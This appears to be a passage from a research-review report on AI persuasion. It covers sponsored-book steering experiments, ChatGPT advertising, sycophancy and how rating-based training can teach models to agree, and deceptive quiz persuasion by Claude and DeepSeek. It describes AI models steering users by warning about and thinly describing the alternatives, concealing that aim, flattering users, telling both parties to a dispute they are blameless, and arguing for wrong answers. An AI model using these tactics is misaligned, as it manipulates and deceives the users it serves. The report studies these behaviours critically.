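*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* tests personalisation without conversation, using only short posts. In each of two experiments, about 650 Americans saw six social media posts for six cancer charities and divided a 10-cent bonus among the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and humans wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a very different sort of person.

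The AI's posts earned slightly more than the humans' in both experiments, 14.2% of the bonus per post against 12.7% in the first and 13.3% against 10.5% in the second. Personalised posts detectably beat generic ones only in the second experiment, by 13.7% to 11.1%. The researchers used the same AI posts both times, so better AI writing can't explain the change. They replaced the human writers, academics and students trained in behavioural science, with ordinary people writing for readers like themselves. The new writers might have helped, but the gain from personalisation didn't differ detectably between human and AI posts, so chance could also explain the change.

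In both experiments, readers rated the AI's posts as clearly less persuasive when they were tailored to the wrong type of person than when they were generic. Human-written posts showed no such drop. GPT-4.5 may have followed the profiles more closely than the human writers did, which would make a mistaken profile more obvious.

### What was left months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the participants in their four experiments to a follow-up survey. Of those in the first three experiments, 2,782 rated the same policy positions again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on them had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

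Much of the fading probably happens early. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) quotes David Rand, a senior author of two earlier studies of political chatbots, as saying that about half the effect remained after one month in Britain and a third in the United States.

About four and a half months after their conversation, participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 and could again give some of it to Save the Children. By then, the researchers couldn't detect any effect of either the AI or the canvassers. The charity keeps what it received the first time, so fading doesn't matter much to someone who needs people to agree only once. It matters more for anything people have to renew. If an assistant sold the three-month gym plan this way, its customers could well be no keener than anyone else to renew when the three months ended.

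It is hard to tell from the second decision whether giving had been good for the participants. There was no sign that they gave less than the control group the second time, as they might have if they regretted their gift. But they apparently didn't give more either, as they should have if the AI had left them with a lasting belief that Save the Children was a good use of their money. Perhaps they forgot what it had told them.

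Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain if participants were only telling researchers what they seemed to want to hear. This is a reasonable defence of the results on opinions, but it doesn't extend to donations, because no detectable effect on donations remained and participants could please a researcher at little cost by giving away part of a £1 bonus.

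### Small sums and paid attention

All of these requests were small. Most decisions about money involved £1 or less, and signing exposed people to little more than some future emails from a campaign.

In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly set each person's bonus at 50p, £1, £2 or £4. The AI raised donations by 8p overall and by 12p among people with £2 or £4, which implies about 4p among the rest if the groups were of similar size. The average bonus was four times as large in the richer half (£3 against 75p), and the increase in donations was about three times as large. This hints that the effect grows with the money available, though not quite in proportion. But the bonuses covered a narrow range, so the result is weak evidence about requests that would put someone's job at risk.

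The researchers also paid people to listen. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter won over, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That would make AI about a quarter to a half cheaper, a useful saving but much smaller than the low price of generating chatbot text might suggest.

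Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that these results haven't carried over to the real world. Any campaign or intelligence agency can use these models, so if they were as powerful as the experiments suggest, the effects should be visible by now. The challenge is fair, but a fundraiser who found a profitable script would have little reason to publish it.

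Accepting any offer that comes with a ten-minute conversation also requires people to give the conversation their attention. Participants in a paid study have already agreed to do that, unlike the households that avoided the door-to-door fundraiser.

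## Steering shoppers by selective description

Someone who asks a chatbot to recommend a book gives it her attention without being paid. She has already decided to choose a book, so a chatbot promoting a particular one only has to make it look like the best choice.

Selective description suits this task because it can lower the apparent value of the alternatives as well as raise that of the offer. In the gym example, the assistant had to raise the plan's apparent value above its $60 price. Suppose instead that a reader can choose one of two free novels, the first worth $4 to her and the second $3, and the assistant is promoting the second. It could praise the second novel until it seemed worth more than $4, or mention that the first starts slowly, so that the first seemed worth only $2. Either way, she takes the second novel and misses out on $1 of value. A true warning can still mislead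 her if the second novel starts just as slowly and the assistant doesn't say so.

### The book-choice experiments

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* measured how far AI models could steer real choices in this way. In two experiments in early 2026, 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks explored a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, priced between $2.99 and $10, and picked one to receive afterwards. Whenever a chatbot searched the catalogue for someone, it got the five closest matches to its query, and the software picked one of the five at random to be sponsored. The sponsored book was therefore no better suited to the reader than the other four, on average, and the chatbot could adapt only its case for the book to that reader.

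The first experiment had three groups of about 400 people. One used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top of the results without identifying them as sponsored. Another talked with a chatbot that showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. The third talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them to choose the sponsored book. The second experiment kept those instructions and added two new groups of the same size. The researchers warned one group that the chatbot would promote some products, and put a "Sponsored" label on those books. For the other group, they told the chatbot to hide its attempts to persuade.

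| Version | Chose a sponsored book | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 18.3% to 26.5% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 22.5% to 31.2% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 56.4% to 65.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 50.6% to 60.4% |
| Persuasive chatbot that conceals its aim | 40.7% | 35.9% to 45.5% |

The neutral chatbot is the best control because it used the same interface and showed the books in the same order. Persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points over that control. About 73% of people would have chosen another book without persuasion, so the persuasion rate was 34.4 ÷ 73.2, or 47%. Putting a book first did little by itself. On the search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, which is indistinguishable from the 20% expected from random choice,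 and the neutral chatbot's share wasn't detectably higher. Each chatbot ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers detected no differences between the models.

The 34-point effect is far larger than the 13 to 20 points that AI conversations added to petition signing, but the tasks were very different. Everyone in these experiments had to choose a book, whereas people could decline to sign a petition. All five books also closely matched the same query, so many readers probably preferred one only slightly, which would make it easier for the chatbot to change their choice.

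Concealment made the chatbot much less persuasive, reducing its success by 20.5 points, though it still did 13.8 points better than the neutral one.

The effect of the labels is less certain. People who had the warning and labels chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often, but the plausible range is from 15.2 points less to 3.8 points more. Labels might do nothing, or they might reduce the chatbot's success by a quarter. The researchers also recruited the labelled group about two weeks after the unlabelled one, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. There is much stronger evidence that labels don't solve the problem, because even with them people chose sponsored books more than twice as often as the neutral chatbot's users did.

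### How the chatbots described the books

The researchers defined eleven strategies, six that make a book more appealing and five that make it less appealing. They used three AI models to check every description from the 1,207 conversations with persuasive chatbots, and counted a strategy only if all three models detected it.

Models described nearly every sponsored book with superlatives or emotional language, which were 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the others. Appeals to popularity were 33 points more common, and plausible but unverifiable claims about a book's reception or cultural importance were 43 points more common. The unverifiable claims are borderline cases of selective description, because one can't tell from the catalogue whether a model learned of a book's glowing reviews during training or made them up. Demonstrably false praise, such as an invented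 award, was only 3 points more common for sponsored books.

Three other strategies were the best predictors of what people chose:

| Strategy | Difference between sponsored and other books | Same difference when concealing | Link with choosing a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the other books | 55 pp | 38 pp | 20.9 pp |
| Thin descriptions of the other books | 42 pp | 8 pp | 18.9 pp |
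| Connecting the sponsored book to the reader's tastes | 65 pp | 33 pp | 11.8 pp |

The last column comes from a regression that estimates the link for each strategy while holding the others constant. If a chatbot warned about every unsponsored book and never about a sponsored one, people chose a sponsored book 20.9 points more often than if it warned about both kinds equally.

The chatbot writes a paragraph about the sponsored book and little more than a genre label for the next one. The short description is easy to overlook because the chatbot has said nothing objectionable. On average, the persuasive chatbot's descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer than its descriptions of other books. The difference was 29 words when it was concealing its aim.

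These figures help explain why concealment reduced sponsored choices so much. The imbalance in thin descriptions shrank by 34 points, which corresponds to 0.34 × 18.9, or about 6 points fewer sponsored choices. The changes in warnings and personalisation correspond to about 4 points each. The researchers attribute 11.8 of the 20.5 lost points to the eleven strategies combined.

### Why the strategies may not be the cause

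The models chose their strategies as each conversation developed, not at random, so something about the conversation could have affected both the strategy and the reader's choice of book. For example, if a reader asks for a funny mystery and the sponsored book is one, the chatbot can easily connect it to her tastes, but she would probably have liked it anyway. If the other four books are gloomy, the chatbot has good reason to warn her about them, but she might have avoided them without the warning.

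The link between personalisation and persuasion may not be causal, as with the political chatbots in Hause Lin and colleagues' study, so the 11.8 points are weak evidence that tailoring the wording works. A direct test would bar some chatbots from mentioning the reader's tastes, or from warning about other books, and keep their other instructions the same.

The researchers conclude that the chatbots persuaded more by diminishing the alternatives than by praising the sponsored book, but the regression can't really establish that. Strong praise showed no link with choice, but nearly every sponsored book received it, so there were hardly any conversations without it to compare. Praise could have contributed a great deal to the 34-point effect without appearing in the regression. The researchers acknowledge this lack of variation, which makes the ranking of strategies much less certain than the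 overall effect.

### The book or a dollar

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them the purpose of the experiment and which books had been sponsored, and let them decide again. (The researchers later found they couldn't deliver the ebooks and paid people the retail price instead, but nobody knew that when making these decisions.)

| Version | Kept the book at first | Kept it after the explanation |
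|---|---|---|
| Search page | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| With warning and labels | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Concealing its aim | 38.2% | 33.0% |

The researchers take the similar rates in the first column as a sign of genuine conviction. They argue that people who had merely gone along with the chatbot would have readily given up its choice for cash. This counts against the idea that people picked the sponsored book just to finish the task. But it doesn't show that the chatbot served them well, because the alternative was a dollar, not the book they would otherwise have picked. A reader steered from a novel she values at $4 to one she values at $3 would keep either over $1, so the rates would not reflect her loss. People who valued both books at less than $1 would take the cash either way.

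The rates were also low in every group. About two-thirds of people preferred $1 to a book they had just chosen, which would have cost them at least $2.99. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the money. It seems that hardly any of these participants would have paid full price for their book. People who do online studies for pay may be especially keen on cash, and some could presumably have borrowed the book from a library. Even so, the experiments are much stronger evidence that a chatbot can redirect a free choice than that it can make a sale.

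If people kept sponsored books as often as other books, about 23% of the persuasive chatbot's users chose a sponsored book and kept it, compared with 8% of the neutral chatbot's users. The gap is then 15 points instead of 34. This estimate is rough, but it is closer to what this report means by acceptance.

In the survey, participants rated their likelihood of reading the chosen book within a month at an average of 4.2 to 4.4 out of 5, depending on the group, although most of them had taken the dollar. Chatbot users rated the overall experience higher than search users did, but they were no more confident that the book was right for them.

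After the explanation, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group. This means that roughly 16% of those who had kept a book gave it up, compared with about 8% in the search group. Dislike of being manipulated can't be the whole reason, because 11% of those who had kept a book after using the neutral chatbot, which described every book evenly, also gave it up. Some people may dislike learning that a chatbot has commercial ties.

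When people made their second decision, they knew which books were sponsored, but they still hadn't been told what the chatbot had left out or that the novel it had dismissed was a better match. A fairer test of whether they had been steered to the wrong book would give everyone equally full descriptions of all five and let them switch.

### Few people noticed

The researchers asked participants whether they had perceived any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were actually sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

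| Version | Reported bias | Share of named books that were sponsored | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| With warning and labels | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealing its aim | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

People who suspected the persuasive chatbot usually named the right books, so the low scores mostly come from people who suspected nothing. About 11% of people reported bias even when the system had only put sponsored books first, and the 14.6% who reported it with the concealing chatbot is not distinguishable from that rate.

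Only 39.9% of the labelled group reported any bias, which is odd because the researchers had told them to expect promotion and had marked the promoted books. The researchers suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with the chatbot's advice. Alternatively, people may not count openly labelled promotion as bias, in which case more of them noticed it than the score indicates. But this group was just as likely as the other persuasion groups to give up their books after the explanation, which fits the researchers' view that people hadn't learned from the labels what the chatbot was doing.

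Shoppers also don't necessarily resist steering when they notice it. The labels and warning roughly doubled the detection score, while the share choosing sponsored books fell by 5.7 points, though that estimate is uncertain.

### One free book, one conversation

Participants weren't spending their own money and had little at stake. The researchers also asked them not to look up the books online. This helped keep outside information from affecting the results, but it made selective description unusually powerful, because it works only while the shopper doesn't know what the chatbot left out. Someone choosing a laptop or a loan has more reason to read other reviews, but also more to lose if she doesn't.

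Each person had only one session. Over many purchases, a shopper might come to trust the assistant more, or grow suspicious after several disappointing books. The experiment can't show which is more likely.

Random sponsorship also limited the harm, because a random pick from five close matches will often be nearly as good as the reader's favourite. A real seller might promote whatever earns it the highest margin, which could be much worse for the customer. It might also promote whatever best fits her profile. The researchers expect that this would make the persuasion stronger, but it could also leave her better off.

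### How ChatGPT carries advertising

Google put ads in its AI search summaries in 2024, as *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* notes. OpenAI followed with ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, starting in the United States. By 21 October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* cites research that counted about 60,000 active advertisers in early October. The ads appear only on the free plan and Go, the cheapest paid plan.

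According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ads are labelled and separate from the chatbot's answers, which they don't influence. The system picks each ad based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to. Someone asking about recipes might see an ad for meal kits. Advertisers don't see the chats, users can turn personalisation off, and the rules for the initial test kept ads away from health, mental health and politics.

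Choosing ads this way tailors the offer. OpenAI has since added an optional feature that also tailors the wording, rewriting an ad's headline and description to suit the conversation, according to CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads*. Most campaigns now use bidding based on clicks or outcomes, as OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports, so the platform has data on which ads get a response.

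If OpenAI's description is accurate, these ads have more in common with the neutral chatbot than with the persuasive one, and placement alone had little effect in the experiments. Keeping the answers independent of advertisers then matters more for protecting users than labeling the ads. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called it "catastrophic" to let advertisers pay for a higher ranking, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*. But outsiders can't easily verify that the answers are independent without access to the model's instructions and records, and the low detection scores suggest that users wouldn't notice if advertisers began to influence them.

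In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced tests of a newer format, Sponsored Agents, in which a user who clicks on an ad can chat with the business's own AI agent. The furniture retailer Wayfair is taking part, according to Digiday's *OpenAI's next ChatGPT ad format*. CNA reports that the agent is clearly labeled and has a separate chat, so the nearest comparison is the persuasive chatbot with labels, whose users chose sponsored books 55.5% of the time. The comparison is loose, because someone who clicks "Chat with us" on a shop's ad knows whose agent it is and probably expects a sales pitch. But the agent could still steer her toward some of the shop's products by describing them more fully than others.

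The ordinary labels on ChatGPT's ads have become less conspicuous. According to AdExchanger, the first ads came in a shaded box with "sponsored" prominently at the top, while the latest have no box and only a small label off to the side. An OpenAI spokesperson told the publication that people shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad. Schoon (2026) reports in *ChatGPT is adding new ads* that the company is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT works on a reply.

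OpenAI wrote in March that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. But similar measures wouldn't have revealed the steering in the book experiments, where the persuasive chatbot's users were at least as satisfied as everyone else.

It is also unclear how well the ads sell. OpenAI cites an online shop whose sales from the ads were three times what it spent on them over 28 days, but mentions no control group. An advertising executive quoted by Digiday said returns had mostly fallen short.

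## Pandering to what people want to hear

The persuasive chatbots in the book experiments changed how the books looked. An assistant can also pander to the customer without changing how the product looks, by agreeing with her or praising her even when better information supports a different response.

Serving what someone wants is different from pandering, though the two can look alike. The gym visitor who believes in heavy weights wants a back that doesn't hurt, so if the assistant knows she is mistaken, it serves her by telling her so and mentioning the pool. A rough test is whether the person would still be glad of the answer if she knew everything the assistant knew. Someone who asks for encouragement before a race usually would be, so encouraging her isn't pandering.

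### Why an informed official follows a mistaken public

Political economists have modelled why an official who knows better might do what voters wrongly want. Suppose an official must decide whether to build a dam. Voters think there is a 70% chance that building it is right, while the official has read the engineers' report and knows whether it is. Half of all officials share the voters' interests and half have private reasons to do the opposite of what is right, but voters can't tell which kind they have elected.

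If officials did what they wanted, those who share the voters' interests would build the dam 70% of the time, and the others 30% of the time. Voters who see a dam should therefore think there is a 70% chance that the official shares their interests, and voters who see no dam should think there is a 30% chance. A replacement has a 50% chance of sharing their interests, so it makes sense for voters to re-elect an official who builds and dismiss one who doesn't.

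Now suppose the report says the dam is a mistake, and the official does share the voters' interests. Let W be what staying in office is worth to her, g what making the right decision is worth to her, and r the chance that voters learn the truth before the election. If they learn it, they keep an official who was right and dismiss one who was wrong. Refusing to build gets her g + rW, while building gets her (1 − r)W. She panders if

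(1 − 2r) × W > g

If W is 10 and g is 4, she panders whenever the chance of voters finding out in time is below 30%.

Pandering can still leave voters better off. If all officials care enough about office to build the dam whatever the report says, the decision is right 70% of the time. If none cared about office, it would be right only 50% of the time, because half of them would deliberately get it wrong. *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games* (2024) defends some pandering for a different reason. In its model, two candidates each have private information, and voters would do best if both leaned somewhat towards what voters already believe. But a candidate could gain by doing something else, so this isn't an equilibrium.

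An AI that people judge by approval is in a similar position to the official. A good rating takes the place of a vote, and r is the chance that the user learns whether the advice was right before rating it. That chance is high for code that either runs or doesn't, and close to zero for advice about a bad back or a quarrel with a friend. The model therefore predicts more pandering in personal advice than in programming. Unlike the official, who cares about office, the AI doesn't need to care about approval, because its training can favour whatever behaviour people approve of.

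### How ratings can teach a model to agree

Developers often train a chatbot by first showing people pairs of replies and recording which they prefer. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a reply. They then adjust the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose 55% of people with a certain mistaken belief prefer a reply that agrees with them to one that corrects them. The reward model will score the agreeable reply slightly higher. A chatbot trained only to maximise that score would agree every time, not 55% of the time, so a slight bias in the ratings can become a consistent habit. In practice, developers limit how far this training can change a model and also train it for other goals. A chatbot might even learn to flatter only users who reward flattery.

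*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), an economic theory of AI errors, cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people's recorded preferences favor answers that match the user's beliefs. Training on those preferences can make a model more sycophantic and less truthful.

Current models differ a lot in how much they pander. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how much a model's stated belief in a claim rises with the user's belief in it, so a model that ignores the user's belief scores zero. When users were mainly asking questions, the flagship models from August 2026 ranged from 1 for Claude Fable 5 (indistinguishable from zero) to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 7. When users assigned tasks instead, Claude Fable 5 rose to 19, GPT-5.6 Sol to 18 and GLM-5.2 to 70. Some of that rise may be harmless, since people who ask for help writing something often want it to reflect their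 own view. But the low scores on questions suggest that developers can largely prevent pandering in answers to questions if they try.

### Sycophantic advice about quarrels

The best-known experiments on how sycophancy affects people are about personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with these writers 51% of the time. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so these rates may not hold for newer models.

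The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

| Experiment | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to make amends |
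|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral style | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply credited to an AI or a human | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own dispute, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 |

These differences between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies were measured on seven-point scales. Neither a friendlier style nor telling people that a human had written the reply detectably changed these outcomes. Sycophancy had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, so flattery may work best when people don't recognize it.

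Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and said they were more likely to use it again. In the first version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, both in an imagined dispute and in the live chat.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from flattery. Everyone in these experiments received advice, so the gap could have arisen because the sycophantic replies hardened people's views, because the critical replies softened them, or both. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised.

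### When people dislike the more accurate assistant

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Three were told to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and the fourth got no such instructions, so it behaved as it ordinarily would. To test accuracy, they had a simulated user repeatedly challenge the assistant's answers to factual questions. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one version of the assistant.

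| Assistant | Correct after repeated challenges | Discussions that changed the person's opinion | Discussions that lowered their confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% |

People liked the objective assistant least. They rated it 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary assistant. The sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one. That could be because the ordinary assistant already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time in separate tests, leaving little to gain from more agreement.

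People's ratings of the four assistants differed clearly, yet people changed their opinions about equally often with each. The assistants may still have differed in persuasiveness, because Naveed and Fain counted opinion changes in any direction and hadn't told the assistants to argue for a particular side. In a second study, 198 people used the assistants to improve emails they had written. Ratings again differed, but the final emails were of similar quality whichever version people used.

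The objective assistant may also have been unpopular because of its tone. The instructions changed both how often it disagreed and how it spoke, so a version that disagreed just as often but more kindly might have done better.

### Praise, emojis and a flood barrier

*Personalized to Persuade* tests how an assistant's warmth affects a decision. Its 407 British participants read about an imaginary city considering a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other services. Participants said whether they approved the budget and how confident they were in the experts, then talked with an assistant that claimed the experts had exaggerated the risks.

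The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but *Personalized to Persuade* varied two features of its replies. Warm versions praised the participant's questions and added emojis. Tailored versions openly mentioned the participant's job, studies or hobbies and explained the arguments with analogies from them.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts (0–100 scale) | Initial approvers who switched to rejecting |
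|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, untailored | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% |

Either feature alone made the assistant less persuasive than the plain version. Combining them was more persuasive than using just one, but no more persuasive than the plain version. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that personal references may clash with a neutral tone and that the analogies, which added about 21 words per reply, may have diluted the arguments.

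The switching rates, however, don't differ detectably between the groups. With only about 70 initial approvers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points. The decision was also imaginary, and no group decided twice without talking to an assistant. Still, if warmth greatly increased acceptance, the experiment should have shown some sign of it. Trust in the assistant didn't rise detectably either.

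The same paper also cites research by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues showing that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

### The gloomy fundraiser

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave a GPT-4o chatbot eight personalities and had it raise money for an invented wildlife charity. Each personality was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Each of 360 people talked with one version for three minutes, then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

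The researchers couldn't detect a difference in donations among the eight personalities. Participants trusted the pessimistic versions less and thought them less competent, but tended to donate slightly more after talking to them. That difference could be chance. If it is real, a likely reason is that a bleak account of dying animals makes the need seem greater, which raises the expected benefit of giving, B. It also makes the conversation less pleasant.

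People who trusted the chatbot more did give more, by about €1 for each extra point of trust. But Genç and colleagues measured trust after the donation, so people may have justified a large gift by deciding that the chatbot was trustworthy. People who already cared about wildlife might also have both given more and liked the chatbot more. A fundraiser who relied on this correlation might therefore make the chatbot more likeable without raising any extra money.

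Being liked could matter more over a long relationship than in one conversation. If an assistant makes one offer per visit, a customer who comes back 12 times instead of 8 hears 50% more offers, so sales to her would rise by half even if flattery made no single offer more attractive. Cheng and colleagues' participants said they would return, but nobody checked whether they did. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a set of five studies with 3,075 participants, suggests another reason to return. If talking to friends starts to feel like hard work, an agreeable chatbot becomes more attractive.

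### Agreement needs a request

Agreeing with people mostly moves them further in the direction they already lean. People who describe a quarrel usually want to hear that they were right, so agreeing with them made them less willing to apologise. Agreement would therefore have been a poor way for an AI to get them to apologise.

The same problem arises with an unwanted offer. If the gym visitor says she would rather swim, an assistant that agrees with her has no reason to bring up the weights room. To sell her the gym plan, it would have to stop telling her what she wants to hear. Even if it made the pitch, it would probably drop it as soon as she hesitated. In the tests by Naveed and Fain, the strongly sycophantic assistant first changed its answer within the first two turns on 86% of the questions.

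A panderer therefore has to connect the agreement to a request. It can look for a belief that already favours the offer, such as the visitor's faith in heavy weights, or praise a quality she would show by accepting, such as her discipline. The petition experiments used a series of small commitments in a similar way, but they sought only a signature, mostly from people who already supported the petition.

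Larger requests are harder to win by pandering, because a person's goodwill has to make up the difference between what they would lose and what they expect to gain. Praise was enough to sell the gym plan, but no amount of sympathy for an engineer's complaints about his employer would make him risk prison by handing over a password.

### Telling each side a different story

When people want incompatible things, a panderer needs to talk to them separately. Suppose the Senate broker promises the Finance seat to both Allen and Baker and asks each for a favour in return. They would both object if he did this at a meeting, but in private each sees a good deal and does the favour, even though only one of them can get the seat. Politicians who promise farmers higher grain prices and city voters cheaper bread face the same problem if both groups hear the same speech. A chatbot usually talks to one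 person at a time, so its users don't hear what it tells anyone else.

Naveed and Fain's tests provide some evidence that models give people incompatible assurances, although the tests concerned verdicts about blame rather than promises. The researchers described each of 1,591 disputes from both sides. The strongly sycophantic assistant told both parties that they weren't at fault in 62.7% of the disputes, the ordinary assistant in 24.6%, and even the objective one in 19.4%. Some disputes may be nobody's fault, so telling both parties this isn't always contradictory. But the ordinary assistant could leave both people in a quarrel feeling vindicated, which would make a compromise harder.

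If enough people compare notes, they will quickly discover that a broker has made them conflicting promises. Suppose a broker has promised the same seat to 10 people, and any two of them have a 1% chance of discussing it. There are 45 pairs, so if the pairs are independent, the chance that at least one pair finds out is about 36%. With 30 people there are 435 pairs, and the chance is about 99%. Having more pairs also helps an honest broker find trades.

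This protection is weaker for strangers, who may never meet, and for vague assurances. Two customers each told that a plan is "ideal for someone like you" would find no contradiction if they compared notes, as two senators both promised the Finance seat would. People also expect a personalised assistant to give different answers to different people, so they may not be suspicious when it does. An auditor can make the comparison instead by opening two accounts, describing the same dispute from a different side in each, and checking whether the assistant agrees with both.

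## Deceiving people into accepting

A broker who promises the same Senate seat to two people goes beyond pandering and deceives at least one of them. A persuader with a poor offer is tempted to do the same, inventing the missing value instead of finding a better deal. But an invented refund only helps persuade the gym visitor if they believe in it, and a profile of the visitor makes it easier to convince them.

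### What a deceiver does with a profile

The story about the refund works only on someone with health insurance, and probably works best on someone who has just claimed for physiotherapy. A deceiver who knows these facts about a target can pick a lie that fits what she already believes. The deceiver also has to choose whom to imitate, since some people trust a letter from their insurer and others act only on a colleague's word. Someone whose back hurts every morning has a reason to hope the offer is real, so she may examine it less carefully.

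Profiles also help deceivers decide whom to leave alone. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking victims. The scammers befriend or court strangers by text for weeks, then steer them into fake investments. One worker described having to learn each target's job, family background, hobbies and investment experience in the first few conversations, after which the team decided whether to continue. Operators dropped people who had little money, people who rarely replied, and people who kept expressing doubts and so would have been the most likely to see through the lie.

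### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some took it alone, while the rest chatted with a human persuader or with the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer, which let them compare truthful and deceptive persuasion. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when people chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and that the advice might not help.

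| Persuader | Correct answers when arguing for the right answer | Correct answers when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was more persuasive with the truth than with falsehoods, relative to the number of answers it could change. People working alone got 29.8% of the answers wrong and 70.2% right. Truthful persuasion raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, a persuasion rate of 41% (12.2 ÷ 29.8). Deception lowered accuracy by more, 15.1 points, but its persuasion rate was 22% (15.1 ÷ 70.2).

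That comparison may still exaggerate the advantage of truth. With two options, someone who guesses is right half the time. If everyone either knew the answer or guessed, about 40% of the answers came from knowledge and 60% from guesses, half of them lucky. If Claude fooled only lucky guessers, it won over 15.1 ÷ 29.8 of them, or 51%. The true rate among people who didn't know the answer is presumably lower, since Claude must have fooled some people who did, but it could easily be as high as the rate for truthful persuasion. People's main protection was what they already knew, and a deceiver with a good profile of someone would know which subjects to avoid.

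A second experiment used another model, DeepSeek v3, and replaced the quiz's forecasting questions with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. DeepSeek's arguments for right answers raised quiz takers' accuracy by 8.3 points, and its arguments for wrong answers lowered it by 17.5 points. On the question types used in both experiments, DeepSeek was detectably more persuasive than the first experiment's human persuaders only when arguing for wrong answers. That comparison isn't randomised, because it uses participants from separate experiments.

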